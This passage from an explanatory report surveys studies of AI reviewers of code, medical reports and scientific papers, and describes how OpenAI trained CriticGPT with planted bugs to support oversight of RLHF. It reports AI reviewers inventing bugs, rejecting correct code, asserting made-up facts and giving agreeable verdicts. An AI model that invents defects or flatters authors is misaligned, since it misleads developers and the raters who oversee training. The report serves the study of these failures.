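| Something is wrong | 551 | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| A rule is needless, excessive or misplaced | 370 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| All, including other concerns | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Together, the three tools raised 132 of the concerns (6.9%). Even when the human reviewer had pointed out wrong content, the best tool found only 5% of the problems. Few of the missed concerns seem trivial, since authors acted on 71% of those with a recorded outcome. However, an author's response was also one of the criteria for including a concern in the list.

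As in c-CRAB, the human reviewers' score is 100% by construction, and nobody measured what share of these concerns a second person would also have raised. In journal peer review, that share was about a quarter, far more than any of these tools achieved. The tools may have scored low partly because they are designed to review code, and 69% of the pull requests in the wider sample also changed other files. Codex also often wrote little, with fewer than 600 characters in 141 of its 446 reviews. The researchers did not test the tools on files without problems, so there is no false-alarm rate.

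Yang, He and Zhou describe a few mistakes by the AI tools. One file for Microsoft's Azure software mentioned a "legacy" folder that did not exist. The human reviewer pointed this out, but OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's strengths. In another Azure project, Codex and Claude Code both told the author that the latest version of Java with long-term support was 25, not 21. The researchers call this an invented fact, but Java 25 became a long-term-support release in September 2025. The tools may have judged an older file by newer facts, which can happen in any test that uses old documents.

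### Where the evidence for an error lies

Some errors are visible within a single sentence. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) gives the example of a paper that says a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", although 0.08 is above the usual limit for significance. Other errors only show up when the reader compares two parts of a document, such as an abstract that reports a 2.5-fold speed-up and a results section that reports 2.25. Readers need outside knowledge to recognise a third type, which contradicts nothing in the document. Many concerns about instruction files are of this third type, because whether a rule is missing or needless depends on how the project's developers work.

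One test of radiology reports, the written descriptions of medical scans, shows how much this can matter for the same checker. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, took 256 reports and made four copies of each, with a different type of error in each copy. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, whether each of the 1,024 copies contained an error and, if so, which type. These are its results for CT, MRI and X-ray reports combined:

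| Type of error | Example | Flagged the report | Also named the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable advice | Urgent scan recommended straight after normal findings | 78% | 70% |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | Stable cancer described as progressing | 79% | 58% |
| Wrong location | Lesion moved from the right side of the brain to the left | 68% | 52% |
| Physically impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 13% |

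The advice to have an urgent scan conflicts with the sentence before it, so a careful reader needs little medical knowledge to notice the problem. The phrase "metal calcifications" reads smoothly and conflicts with nothing else in the report. To notice that error, a reader has to know that calcifications are deposits of calcium salts. GPT-4.1 almost certainly has this knowledge, so it probably failed to apply it while checking the text.

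Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues say that any radiologist would recognise this error at once, but no radiologists took the test. All 1,024 reports contained an error, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100% in the first results column. The second column is a better guide, although a model that named the wrong error type may still have noticed the actual error. The researchers used one basic prompt and ran it once, and newer models may do better.

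### Radiology reports

AI's clearest lead over people is in proofreading radiology reports. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, collected 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists checked every report and found errors in 4,431 (4.6%). The errors included findings missing from the conclusion, "left" written for "right", wrong units and typos. The radiologists did not look at the scans, so these errors exclude anything the original radiologist overlooked or misread in the image.

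Three other radiologists and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then checked 300 of the faulty reports, which contained 335 errors. An error counted as found only if the reviewer put it in the correct one of five categories.

| Checker | Errors correctly identified | Share | Time per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 320 | 96% | 6 seconds |
| Radiologist with 10 years' experience | 223 | 67% | 56 seconds |
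| Radiologist with 6 years' experience | 178 | 53% | 61 seconds |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 152 | 45% | 68 seconds |

The table probably overstates the gap, because a radiologist who noticed an error but chose the wrong category got no credit. The radiologists also worked without the scans and patient histories they would normally have. Because all 300 reports contained errors, this comparison cannot show whether the radiologists or Qwen3 raised more false alarms.

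On the full collection, Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and about one in ten of its flags was wrong, which implies roughly 500 false alarms among 91,151 clean reports. The researchers chose Qwen3 because it had done best of five models on 10,000 of the same reports, so these results may favour it slightly. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was 98% at this hospital and 94% on 44,839 reports from a second one.

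The senior radiologists who made the list did not find every error on their own either. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement on which reports were faulty was 79%, on a measure that ignores the many reports both considered clean. Careful people overlook or dispute many errors of this type, so a fast second check could be useful even to experienced staff.

Radiologists did much better in an earlier test. According to *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, researchers in Cologne inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports. Two senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors on average, and four less senior ones found 80.0%. GPT-4 found 82.7%, and the best radiologist found 94.7%. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the 45% to 67% in the Kunming test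 is not a fixed detection rate for humans. GPT-4's result is also out of date, since the model is from 2023.

False alarms can make a checker with good recall impractical. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* describes a test on 1,000 reports from an American hospital database. A single prompt produced 192 flags, of which 12 were correct. Adding a step to recheck the flags cut the total to 88, of which 14 were correct.

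The researchers attribute the low precision to how rare errors are. Rarity does matter, because a checker that wrongly flags 1% of clean reports will raise about 10 false alarms per 1,000 reports, nearly as many as the real errors found here. But the single prompt wrongly flagged about 18% of all reports, compared with roughly 0.5% for Qwen3 in Kunming. Differences in the models, prompts or definition of an error must explain most of that gap. For example, the Kunming list includes typing and punctuation mistakes, so flagging one counts as a success.

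### Clinical notes

Wrong diagnoses and treatments are harder to check than typing mistakes, because the reader may need medical knowledge. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one medical error. Most come from medical exam questions. To create an error in these, the researchers put a wrong answer into the patient's story, so a checker needs to know the right one. The other 488 are real notes from three American hospital systems, and half contain an inserted error that contradicts at least two other parts of the note.

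Two doctors checked 569 of the 925 texts in the final test, while the AI models checked all 925. The table shows how often each correctly judged whether a text contained an error.

| Checker | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| o1-preview | 72.9% | 57.6% | 67.5% |

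Both doctors were more accurate than every model, though the second doctor's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 1.4 points. Based on the published figures, OpenAI's o1-preview flagged about 95% of the 475 faulty texts, more than either doctor in every category of error. But it also flagged about 62% of the 450 correct texts, so a hospital that used it to screen notes would have had to recheck most of the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of the faulty texts and 22% of the correct ones.

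Claude and the second doctor did better on the hospital notes than on the exam questions, as one would expect if contradictions inside a document are easier to spot than errors that require medical knowledge. But o1-preview and the first doctor did worse on the notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview had seen texts like the exam questions in training, while the hospital notes were private. Real notes may also contain more odd phrasing that a checker could mistake for an error. Familiarity with a type of document can therefore matter as much as whether the evidence of an error is in the document itself.

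All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show how current models perform. The dataset is still in use, for example in the test suite *Medmarks* (2026). It covers only one language and a narrow range of errors, and the multilingual *MedErrBench* (2026) addresses both limits.

### Published papers

Human reviewers often miss errors that researchers insert into papers. In an experiment described in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, peer reviewers found on average 3 of 9 significant errors in manuscripts about medical trials, and nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* reports that GPT-4 once found 7 of 13 inserted errors, about as many as human reviewers did.

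Errors that authors later admitted are a more realistic test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 such errors, 32 of which had led to retractions. The papers' authors had confirmed each error when they withdrew the paper or answered a critic on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Errors in equations and proofs were the most common (37), followed by duplicated images (27) and data that did not match between text, tables and figures (18).

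SPOT has no human scores and no papers known to be free of errors. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors in a single pass, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Experts read the unmatched reports by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the papers to see whether any described real errors that nobody had listed. They found only one, a wrong unit.

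Comparing two parts of a document can produce false alarms. One paper, on making a porous material, gave two very different concentrations for an acid, and o3 reported a contradiction. One figure was the concentration before mixing and the other was the concentration in the final mixture, but the paper did not show the calculation that connects them.

Newer models do much better on some of these errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and Google's tool, which checks each part of a paper separately, found 89.7%.

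Jayaram and colleagues compare these scores with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers all the SPOT errors, including the duplicated images, which o3 never found. On the 48 errors that a reader can detect without figures, o3 found 34.6%. The Google team also acknowledges using a more lenient grader than Son and colleagues did. The improvement is therefore smaller than the difference between 21.1% and 55.2%.

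The models may also have learned of some errors from their training data or the web. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024 onwards so that the models they tested would not have seen them, but newer models are more likely to have been trained on these papers. Google's tool can also search the web, where the withdrawal notices are public. Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision on the SPOT papers, but they surveyed authors who tried an earlier version of the tool on their own work. Only 56% of 124 respondents at one computer science conference and 65% of 733 at another found the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

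Alharbi's results by error type fit the pattern in the radiology test. He gave two older open-weight models 55 conference manuscripts with 145 inserted errors, and they found 12.1% of the errors. When the models received only the text, the better one, Pixtral-Large, found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, which can be spotted without checking the rest of the paper, but only 36% of the numbers that contradicted another part of the paper. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. They also didn't reliably use the figures to find errors that only the figures could expose. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not received.

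### Contracts

The available comparisons between AI and lawyers are older. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), GPT-4 had an F-score of 0.87 for deciding whether contracts contained legal issues, level with outsourced legal reviewers and slightly better than junior lawyers. The models were less reliable at locating the issues in the text, particularly when they had no written standard for the contract. Without a standard, the reviewer has to know which terms are normal instead of mainly comparing two texts.

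An earlier test used software from LawGeex that was not a language model. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that the software scored 94% on five non-disclosure agreements, while 20 American lawyers averaged 85%. Senior academic lawyers wrote the model answers. Individual lawyers varied widely. One found only 55% of the issues in one agreement, while the best outscored the software. The scores do not separate missed issues from false alarms, so they do not show how often the lawyers or the software objected to a sound clause.

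## Do AI reviewers favour style over correctness, and why?

The complaint that AI reviewers favour style over correctness can mean three things: that they devote a larger share of their comments to style than human reviewers do, that they treat minor problems as more serious than they are, or that the problems they add to a review are mostly minor. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a reviewer that reports ten naming problems and labels them all "minor" writes mostly about style but doesn't exaggerate its importance.

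### Do more of the comments concern style?

On GitHub as a whole, AI and human reviewers devote about the same share of their comments to style and other code improvements. The share was roughly 55% for the AI reviewers that Zhong and colleagues studied and 49% to 55% for people. According to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025), human reviewers often discuss maintainability instead of function, even in files that contain defects.

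About 40% of the AI comments concerned defects, compared with at most 16% of human comments on human-written code. People asked far more questions. Among comments about defects and code improvement only, defects make up roughly 42% of the AI comments and at most 25% of the human ones. Zhong and colleagues also sorted these comments into finer types, such as documentation, validation and logic. On human-written code, the AI mix did not differ significantly from the human mix, so the AI's suggestions for improvement were not noticeably more trivial in topic than people's.

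CodeRabbit also leans towards defects. Among the comments developers replied to, Lin and colleagues found more functional concerns than maintainability ones, and 43.3% were of the narrower type "functional defect". But the complaint that AI reviewers favour style does fit some products and documents. Only 20% of Claude Code's comments on GitHub concerned defects, and AI reviewers of instruction files commented on spelling and layout far more often than human reviewers did.

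A high share of defect comments can come from finding bugs or from inventing them, because these counts record only a comment's topic.

The volume of AI comments may explain why complaints about AI reviewers favouring style are so common. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, developers did not adopt about 44,500 AI suggestions for code improvement, compared with about 8,200 human ones. A developer can therefore see many more unwanted style suggestions from AI reviewers than from colleagues, even though code improvement makes up a similar share of AI and human comments.

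### What reviewers criticise in papers

AI reviewers of scientific papers also concentrate on whether the work is sound. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, compared eight models with human experts on nearly 700 papers that the ICLR conference had rejected. They later published the study as *Mind the Blind Spots*. The models came from the GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek families, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison had four steps:

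1. GPT-4o extracted the strengths and weaknesses from each paper's meta-review, the summary that explains the conference's decision, and added details from the individual reviews.
2. Each of the eight models wrote its own review of the paper.
3. Another model labelled every point with the part of the paper it concerned (such as the method or the experiments) and the quality it judged (validity, novelty, impact or clarity).
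4. The researchers measured how often the AI and the experts raised points with the same labels.

Both groups criticised validity most, but the AI reviewers focused on it more heavily than the experts, who spread their points more evenly across validity, novelty and clarity. Clarity is the closest of these to style, so this result doesn't fit the usual complaint that AI reviewers favour style over correctness. The table gives F1 scores for how well three of the models matched the experts on weaknesses.

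| Quality criticised | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clarity | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Impact | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Novelty | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The 0.95 for validity is weak evidence that the models understood the papers, because a reviewer can match the experts on validity by criticising it every time. Three different models got the same score, which suggests that they did so in practically every paper, as the experts nearly always did. The models' main weakness was novelty, which they often praised and rarely criticised.

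The labels don't show whether a criticism was right or important. A request for one more experiment counts as a point about validity, even if the experiment would change nothing. The meta-reviews also leave out many of the small points that individual reviewers made, so the experts may have made more minor criticisms than this comparison suggests.

### Do AI reviewers overrate minor problems?

The evidence that AI reviewers overrate minor problems comes mainly from reviews of scientific papers. Scientists rating AI reviews often complained that a criticism was accurate but less serious than the AI made it sound, and respondents at the AAAI-26 conference thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more than the human reviews did.

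However, the models that Shin and colleagues tested were too lenient in their final verdicts. The conference had rejected every paper, but GPT-4o, the strictest model, recommended rejecting only 28% of them, compared with 3.4% for o1 and 0.7% for the smaller Llama model. Models that consistently exaggerated problems would probably reject too many papers. These models seem to be poor at judging how much a weakness matters, and can overestimate or underestimate it. A general tendency to be agreeable could also produce lenient verdicts, however much weight the models gave each weakness.

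The code review benchmark CRBugBench, by Yang, He and colleagues, asks for findings in order of severity, so the order of an AI's comments shows which problems it treats as serious. When Claude Opus 5 named the known bug within its first ten comments, the bug was in its first comment 55% of the time and in its first three 82% of the time. Its reviews averaged 6.3 comments, so a random order would have put the bug first only about one time in six. The AI reviewer generally ranked a real bug above its other comments rather than overrating trivia. Nobody checked whether the remaining comments were in order of severity.

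### Do they add mostly minor findings?

The strongest support for this version of the complaint is a controlled experiment, cited by Yang, He and colleagues, in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more low-severity problems but no more severe ones. In benchmarks of known bugs, however, AI reviewers found severe bugs more often than less severe ones, and Claude Opus 5 identified 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

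Both results can be true, because an AI can find the known bug and also make minor remarks that the benchmark doesn't count. The prompt also matters, because CRBugBench's standard prompt encourages reviewers to report only important findings.

Paper reviews offer a more direct test, because experts rated every criticism. They gave the highest significance rating to 57.6% of the correct AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made. So most of the AI's additions were not minor, although its reviews were limited to five criticisms and it was asked for significant problems. For code, AI reviewers clearly add some severe findings, but it is unclear what share of their additions are severe.

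### One function, two comments

An example shows why a style comment is easier to write than a bug report. Suppose a pull request for an online shop adds this Python function, which should take a percentage off orders of 100 euros or more:

```python
def calc(order, pct):
    if order.total >= 100:
        order.total -= order.total * pct / 100
    return order.total
```

The name `calc` is awkward because it doesn't describe what the function calculates. A reviewer can see this from the first line and suggest `apply_discount`. The comment is almost impossible to refute, and the author can accept it in seconds or ignore it without harm.

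The function may also have a serious bug. It returns the discounted total, but its third line also changes the total stored in the order. If the checkout page calls the function to display the price and the payment code calls it again to charge the card, the customer gets the discount twice. With a 10% discount on a 200-euro order, the page shows 180 euros and the shop charges 162.

To report this bug with confidence, a reviewer has to:

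1. notice that the function changes the order as well as returning a number;
2. find every place that calls the function, which may be in files the pull request doesn't touch;
3. check whether the two calls use the same copy of the order, or whether the payment code loads a fresh one from the database;
4. check that nothing restores the original total between the calls;
5. work through an example, or run the code, to confirm the wrong charge.

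If the payment code loads a fresh copy with the original total, the customer pays the right price and the bug report is a false alarm. Whether the four lines are correct therefore depends on code elsewhere.

A reviewer can also write comments that sound like bug reports without investigating anything, such as "What if `order` is empty?", "Should `>=` be `>`?" or "What if `pct` is more than 100?" Each would point to a real defect in some program, but whether it does here depends on what the shop wants and what the rest of the code allows.

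The way a reviewer is scored can encourage easy comments. Suppose that authors accept 60% of naming comments, and that an unchecked guess about the double discount is right 30% of the time. A reviewer scored only on the share of its comments that are accepted does better by commenting on the name and not mentioning the bug, even though the bug could cost the shop money on every discounted order.

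### Prompts that ask for faults

AI reviewers may write weak comments partly because they are prompted to find problems whether or not there are any. The clearest evidence concerns overcorrection, the tendency to reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public test sets and paired each with a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models read the task and one solution, then judged whether the code met the requirement without running it.

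The researchers used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain and fix the code if its answer was no. These are the results for the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval, one of the test sets:

| Model | Correct code rejected: yes/no only | Correct code rejected: with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: yes/no only | Buggy code accepted: with explanation and fix |
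|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The longest prompt made all five models reject more correct code than the shortest one did, on all three test sets. It also helped them accept fewer buggy programs on HumanEval. On MBPP, a larger test set, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none, so it wrongly rejected about 14 more correct programs for each additional buggy one it caught.

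Jin and Chen found 61 answers in which GPT-4o contradicted itself. In 93% of them, it rejected the code but gave an explanation that read as though the code was correct.

Few of the 4,190 false rejections concerned style. The reviewers blamed the program's logic in 48.2% of them, an invented requirement in 14.1%, a boundary such as `>=` instead of `>` in 13.2%, and a misreading of the task in 11.7%, which leaves at most 12.8% for complaints about readability. As in the discount example, these defect claims are easy to make, and they suggest that a model under pressure to find a fault will often invent a bug.

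The experiment left little room for style complaints, though, because the prompt asked whether the code met a requirement and told the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. A reviewer with an open-ended prompt might comment on naming instead. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that some task descriptions are vague enough that a rejected solution could be wrong under another reasonable reading.

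Newer models overcorrect too, though probably less. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A model then reviewed each draft without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version. The study used hidden tests to check which programs worked.

| Author | Reviewer | Working drafts | Broken by the review | Faulty drafts | Repaired by the review |
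|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 5 | 33 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 6 | 33 | 21 |

Reviews broke between 3% and 12% of the working drafts. This is far below the false rejection rates in the earlier study, but the figure leaves out many false alarms, because the code still passes the tests when a model wrongly suspects a bug and makes a harmless change. The prompt also asked reviewers to look for inefficiencies, and some may have broken a program while trying to make it faster.

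In these results, a reviewer's false alarms matter more when the author makes fewer errors, because there are fewer faults to repair. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 faulty drafts, and both reviewers fixed far more of its programs than they broke. Claude's drafts had only 10 faults, and GPT-5.5 broke more of those programs than it fixed.

The prompt may also have influenced how many weaknesses the models listed in the paper study by Shin and colleagues. Its template had three slots for strengths and three for weaknesses. The Llama models averaged 3.17 strengths and 3.15 weaknesses, with little variation from paper to paper, while human experts raised very different numbers. A template like this could push a model to invent or inflate weaknesses in an excellent paper, but the study could not test this because it included only rejected papers.

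Prompts clearly change how readily a model reports a fault, but it is less certain how much they change the balance between style comments and bug reports. To measure that, researchers would need to give one model the same code under several prompts and classify every comment. Jin and Chen varied the prompt but asked only about correctness. Yang, He and colleagues compared a selective prompt with a comprehensive one but counted only known bugs.

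### Learning from human comments

Language models learn from public text that includes code reviews, and researchers trained some earlier models specifically to review code. If most human comments concern maintainability, a model that imitates them will write mostly about maintainability too. It will also learn the wrong priorities, because the comments people write most often are not the ones they find most useful. In a survey by Turzo and Bosu, described in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*, developers ranked comments on functional defects, validation, logic, interfaces and alternative solutions as the five most useful types. Comments on documentation, code organisation and visual presentation ranked lower.

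Imitation doesn't explain the behaviour of current products well. If it were the main cause, AI reviewers would comment on the same mix of topics as people, but a larger share of their comments is about defects. They would also ask many questions, which they rarely do. Reviews from Cursor and Claude Code would be similar, because their models probably learned from much of the same public text, yet Cursor reports almost only defects and Claude Code reports few.

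Imitation of training data may explain more of the focus on style in older systems. Lin and colleagues describe some earlier review models as able to address only superficial coding practices. But those models also saw only a fragment of the changed code, which would limit them to superficial comments however good their training data was.

### What a reviewer can see in the diff

The discount example suggests another cause, since a reviewer can judge a name from the changed lines but often needs other files or a test run to judge correctness. The known-bug benchmarks support this. In CRBugBench, AI reviewers were much more likely to find a bug if it was visible in the diff, and they seldom ran the code. They had access to the whole project, so their limits come partly from what they choose to check.

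Finding the cause of a bug is hard even when all the code is available. Jin and Chen looked at cases where a model had correctly rejected a buggy program and compared its explanation with the known bug. Depending on the model and the test set, the explanations described the right symptom, such as a wrong result, in 91% to 100% of cases, but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%.

In one case, a function that counts digits stopped too early because its loop compared a number with 12 instead of 0. The model noticed that the result would be wrong but blamed missing logic instead of the wrong value. An author who trusts such an explanation may fix the wrong thing. The exact rates are uncertain because types of bug can overlap and another model did the matching, but the gap is large.

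But judging maintainability can also require files outside the diff, for example to see whether a new function duplicates an existing one or follows the project's usual design. In the c-CRAB benchmark, AI reviewers reproduced few of the maintainability concerns that people had raised, and in CRBugBench people had their clearest advantage on bugs that affect maintainability. Limited context therefore favours minor comments about names, formatting and documentation over comments about bugs or design problems.

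### Not knowing what is normal

A comment can be reasonable in general but wrong for a particular project. If every pricing function in the shop's code has a short name like `calc`, renaming this one would make the code less consistent. Developers often gave this kind of reason, both in the unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read and when rejecting CodeRabbit's maintainability comments.

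The models' weak results in judging the novelty of papers may have a similar cause. A reviewer has to compare an idea with earlier work to call it unoriginal, but the prompt Shin and colleagues used supplied only the paper. The models could see the authors' claim that the method was new, which may be why they praised novelty so often. The scientists who rated AI reviews of *Nature*-family papers likewise complained most often that the AI did not know what their field treats as normal.

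Not knowing a project's norms doesn't make an AI reviewer write more about style, but it makes more of its comments seem pedantic. Giving the reviewer more information about the project might help. CodeRabbit can draw on a project's past issues and on lessons from developers' feedback, and Lin and colleagues found that developers accepted a growing share of its comments between its release in September 2023 and September 2025. The tool probably improved in other ways over those two years, so the increase may not be due to project knowledge.

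### Raters who cannot check

AI companies train models partly by having people compare possible answers and making the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Suppose a rater has to choose between the naming comment and the report of a double discount. The naming comment is obviously true. The bug report takes much longer to check, and a rater who sees only the function can't check it at all.

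When a model is trained on human ratings, cautious raters may prefer a safe comment about naming, which would teach the model to write about style. Raters who are impressed by technical detail may prefer a confident bug report even if it is false, which would teach the model to invent defects. The false rejections in the overcorrection study look more like the second effect, but the study did not examine how the models were trained, so it cannot show that ratings were the cause.

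Other evidence shows only that a judge can accept fluent but unsupported claims, as the AI judge that rated criticisms of scientific papers sometimes did.

Rating instructions can also omit the most important criterion, whether a comment is true. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to sort and rate human review comments. Its prompt describes a good comment as "concise, relevant, clear, useful, and complete", a list that leaves out accuracy. A false report of a double discount could meet most of these criteria.

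Researchers could test this explanation by training the same model twice, once with raters who judge each comment only by reading it and once with raters who already know where the bug is. The second group would rate fluent false claims much lower.

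## How was CriticGPT trained to find bugs, and did it beat paid reviewers?

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-generation critic (an AI reviewer trained specifically to point out errors), using raters who knew where the bugs were because they had planted them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the training and compares CriticGPT with paid programmers. Both reviewed the same buggy programs, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on old pull requests. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is now better evidence of what the training method changed than of what AI reviewers can do.

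OpenAI wanted the critic for its own training process. ChatGPT learns partly from contractors' choices between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the contractors overlook a bug, training rewards code that only looks right. A critic that pointed out bugs could help them rate answers more accurately. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means helping people judge AI output that they could not easily check alone.

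### An earlier critic for summaries

CriticGPT developed from an OpenAI experiment on written summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate criticisms that people had written. They then asked people to find flaws in summaries, and showed some participants up to eight of the model's criticisms. Those participants found about 50% more flaws than the ones without this help. Minor flaws made up the largest part of the increase, but people also found more major and critical ones.

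Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers also checked whether the other criticisms were valid, and accepted 71% of those from people with help and 73% of those from people without, so the help did not noticeably increase the share of false criticisms. However, the model's criticisms on their own were helpful much less often than those written by people.

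For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used a larger model, switched from summaries to code, and trained the critic on ratings of its own critiques instead of having it imitate people.

### How contractors planted the bugs

The programs came from real ChatGPT training data. Each item was a user's question and ChatGPT's answer, and the team used only answers in which at least half of the lines were Python code. For most of the training data, a contractor then did the following:

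1. Edited the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. Described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review.
3. Ran an existing AI critic on the edited code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.
4. Rated and ranked four critiques of the edited code, three by AI models and one made from the contractor's own description.

The paper illustrates this with a function that should create *n* separate empty lists:

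```python
# ChatGPT's version
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After the contractor's edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The edited version creates one list and repeats it *n* times. The result looks correct when printed, but adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them. The edit is short and neat, and a reviewer who doesn't know how Python copies lists could easily approve it.

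The check against an existing critic mainly removes bugs that the critic would almost always catch. If the critic finds a bug with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, it misses the bug at least once in three tries with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug it finds half the time passes the check 87.5% of the time, while one it finds 95% of the time passes only about 14% of the time. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce the rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for themselves and for AI critics. They also updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors first had to fool ChatGPT and later an early CriticGPT.

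Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem (a hallucinated defect), how concise it was, and how good it was overall. The form did not show who had written each critique, but contractors could presumably recognise their own, which they usually rated more highly than independent raters did.

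### Why raters need a known bug

Raters who cannot check a bug report may prefer whichever critique reads best. McAleese and colleagues add that, on ordinary code, raters may also overlook a serious bug that all the critiques missed. Many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, so critiques of them give a model little to learn from.

Knowing about a bug makes it much easier to judge whether a critique catches it. In the paper's example, one critique complains that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive, and another explains that all the lists are the same list. A rater in a hurry might find either comment reasonable, but someone who has just planted the bug knows that the comment about the name misses it.

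The raters' agreement supports this reasoning. On ordinary code that had received low ratings, two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed much more often when the code had a planted bug and the form described it. On planted bugs, they agreed more about whether a critique had found the bug than about the critique's other qualities, such as whether it contained nitpicks.

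McAleese and colleagues also tried training critics without the planted bugs. These critics did far worse, both on planted bugs and on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters produces a worse reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings), which then trains a worse critic. They measured the critics' worse performance only with automatic tests that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. These critics may also have had less training data. The published token counts imply that the training set contained about 7,300 programs with planted bugs and 5,700 without, so removing the first group would have cut the data by more than half unless the team replaced it.

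In a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, gives a similar reason for planting flaws. Nobody knows how good the original answer was, but the version with the added flaw is most likely worse. The label for which answer is better is therefore fairly reliable, even if the original contains other mistakes.

However, a planted bug only helps raters judge whether a critique found that bug. If the critique makes three other claims, raters still have to check those in the usual way. Training therefore gets a reliable signal about missed bugs but a weaker one about false alarms, which may be one reason CriticGPT continued to invent bugs.

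### From ratings to a critic

OpenAI trained the reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, using all the ratings of critiques and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary rating data as its available computing power allowed. It then had the critic write critiques, scored them with the reward model, and used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation to make high-scoring critiques more likely.

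CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same version of the underlying model, but ChatGPT's later training used more computing power. To see what the new data contributed, McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT with about as much computing power as CriticGPT. On ChatGPT's mistakes, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than this version and found more of the real problems. Compared with the full ChatGPT, CriticGPT was more precise but sometimes less thorough. The researchers attribute this partly to the difference in computing power and partly to CriticGPT having become more cautious.

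### Searching for a longer critique

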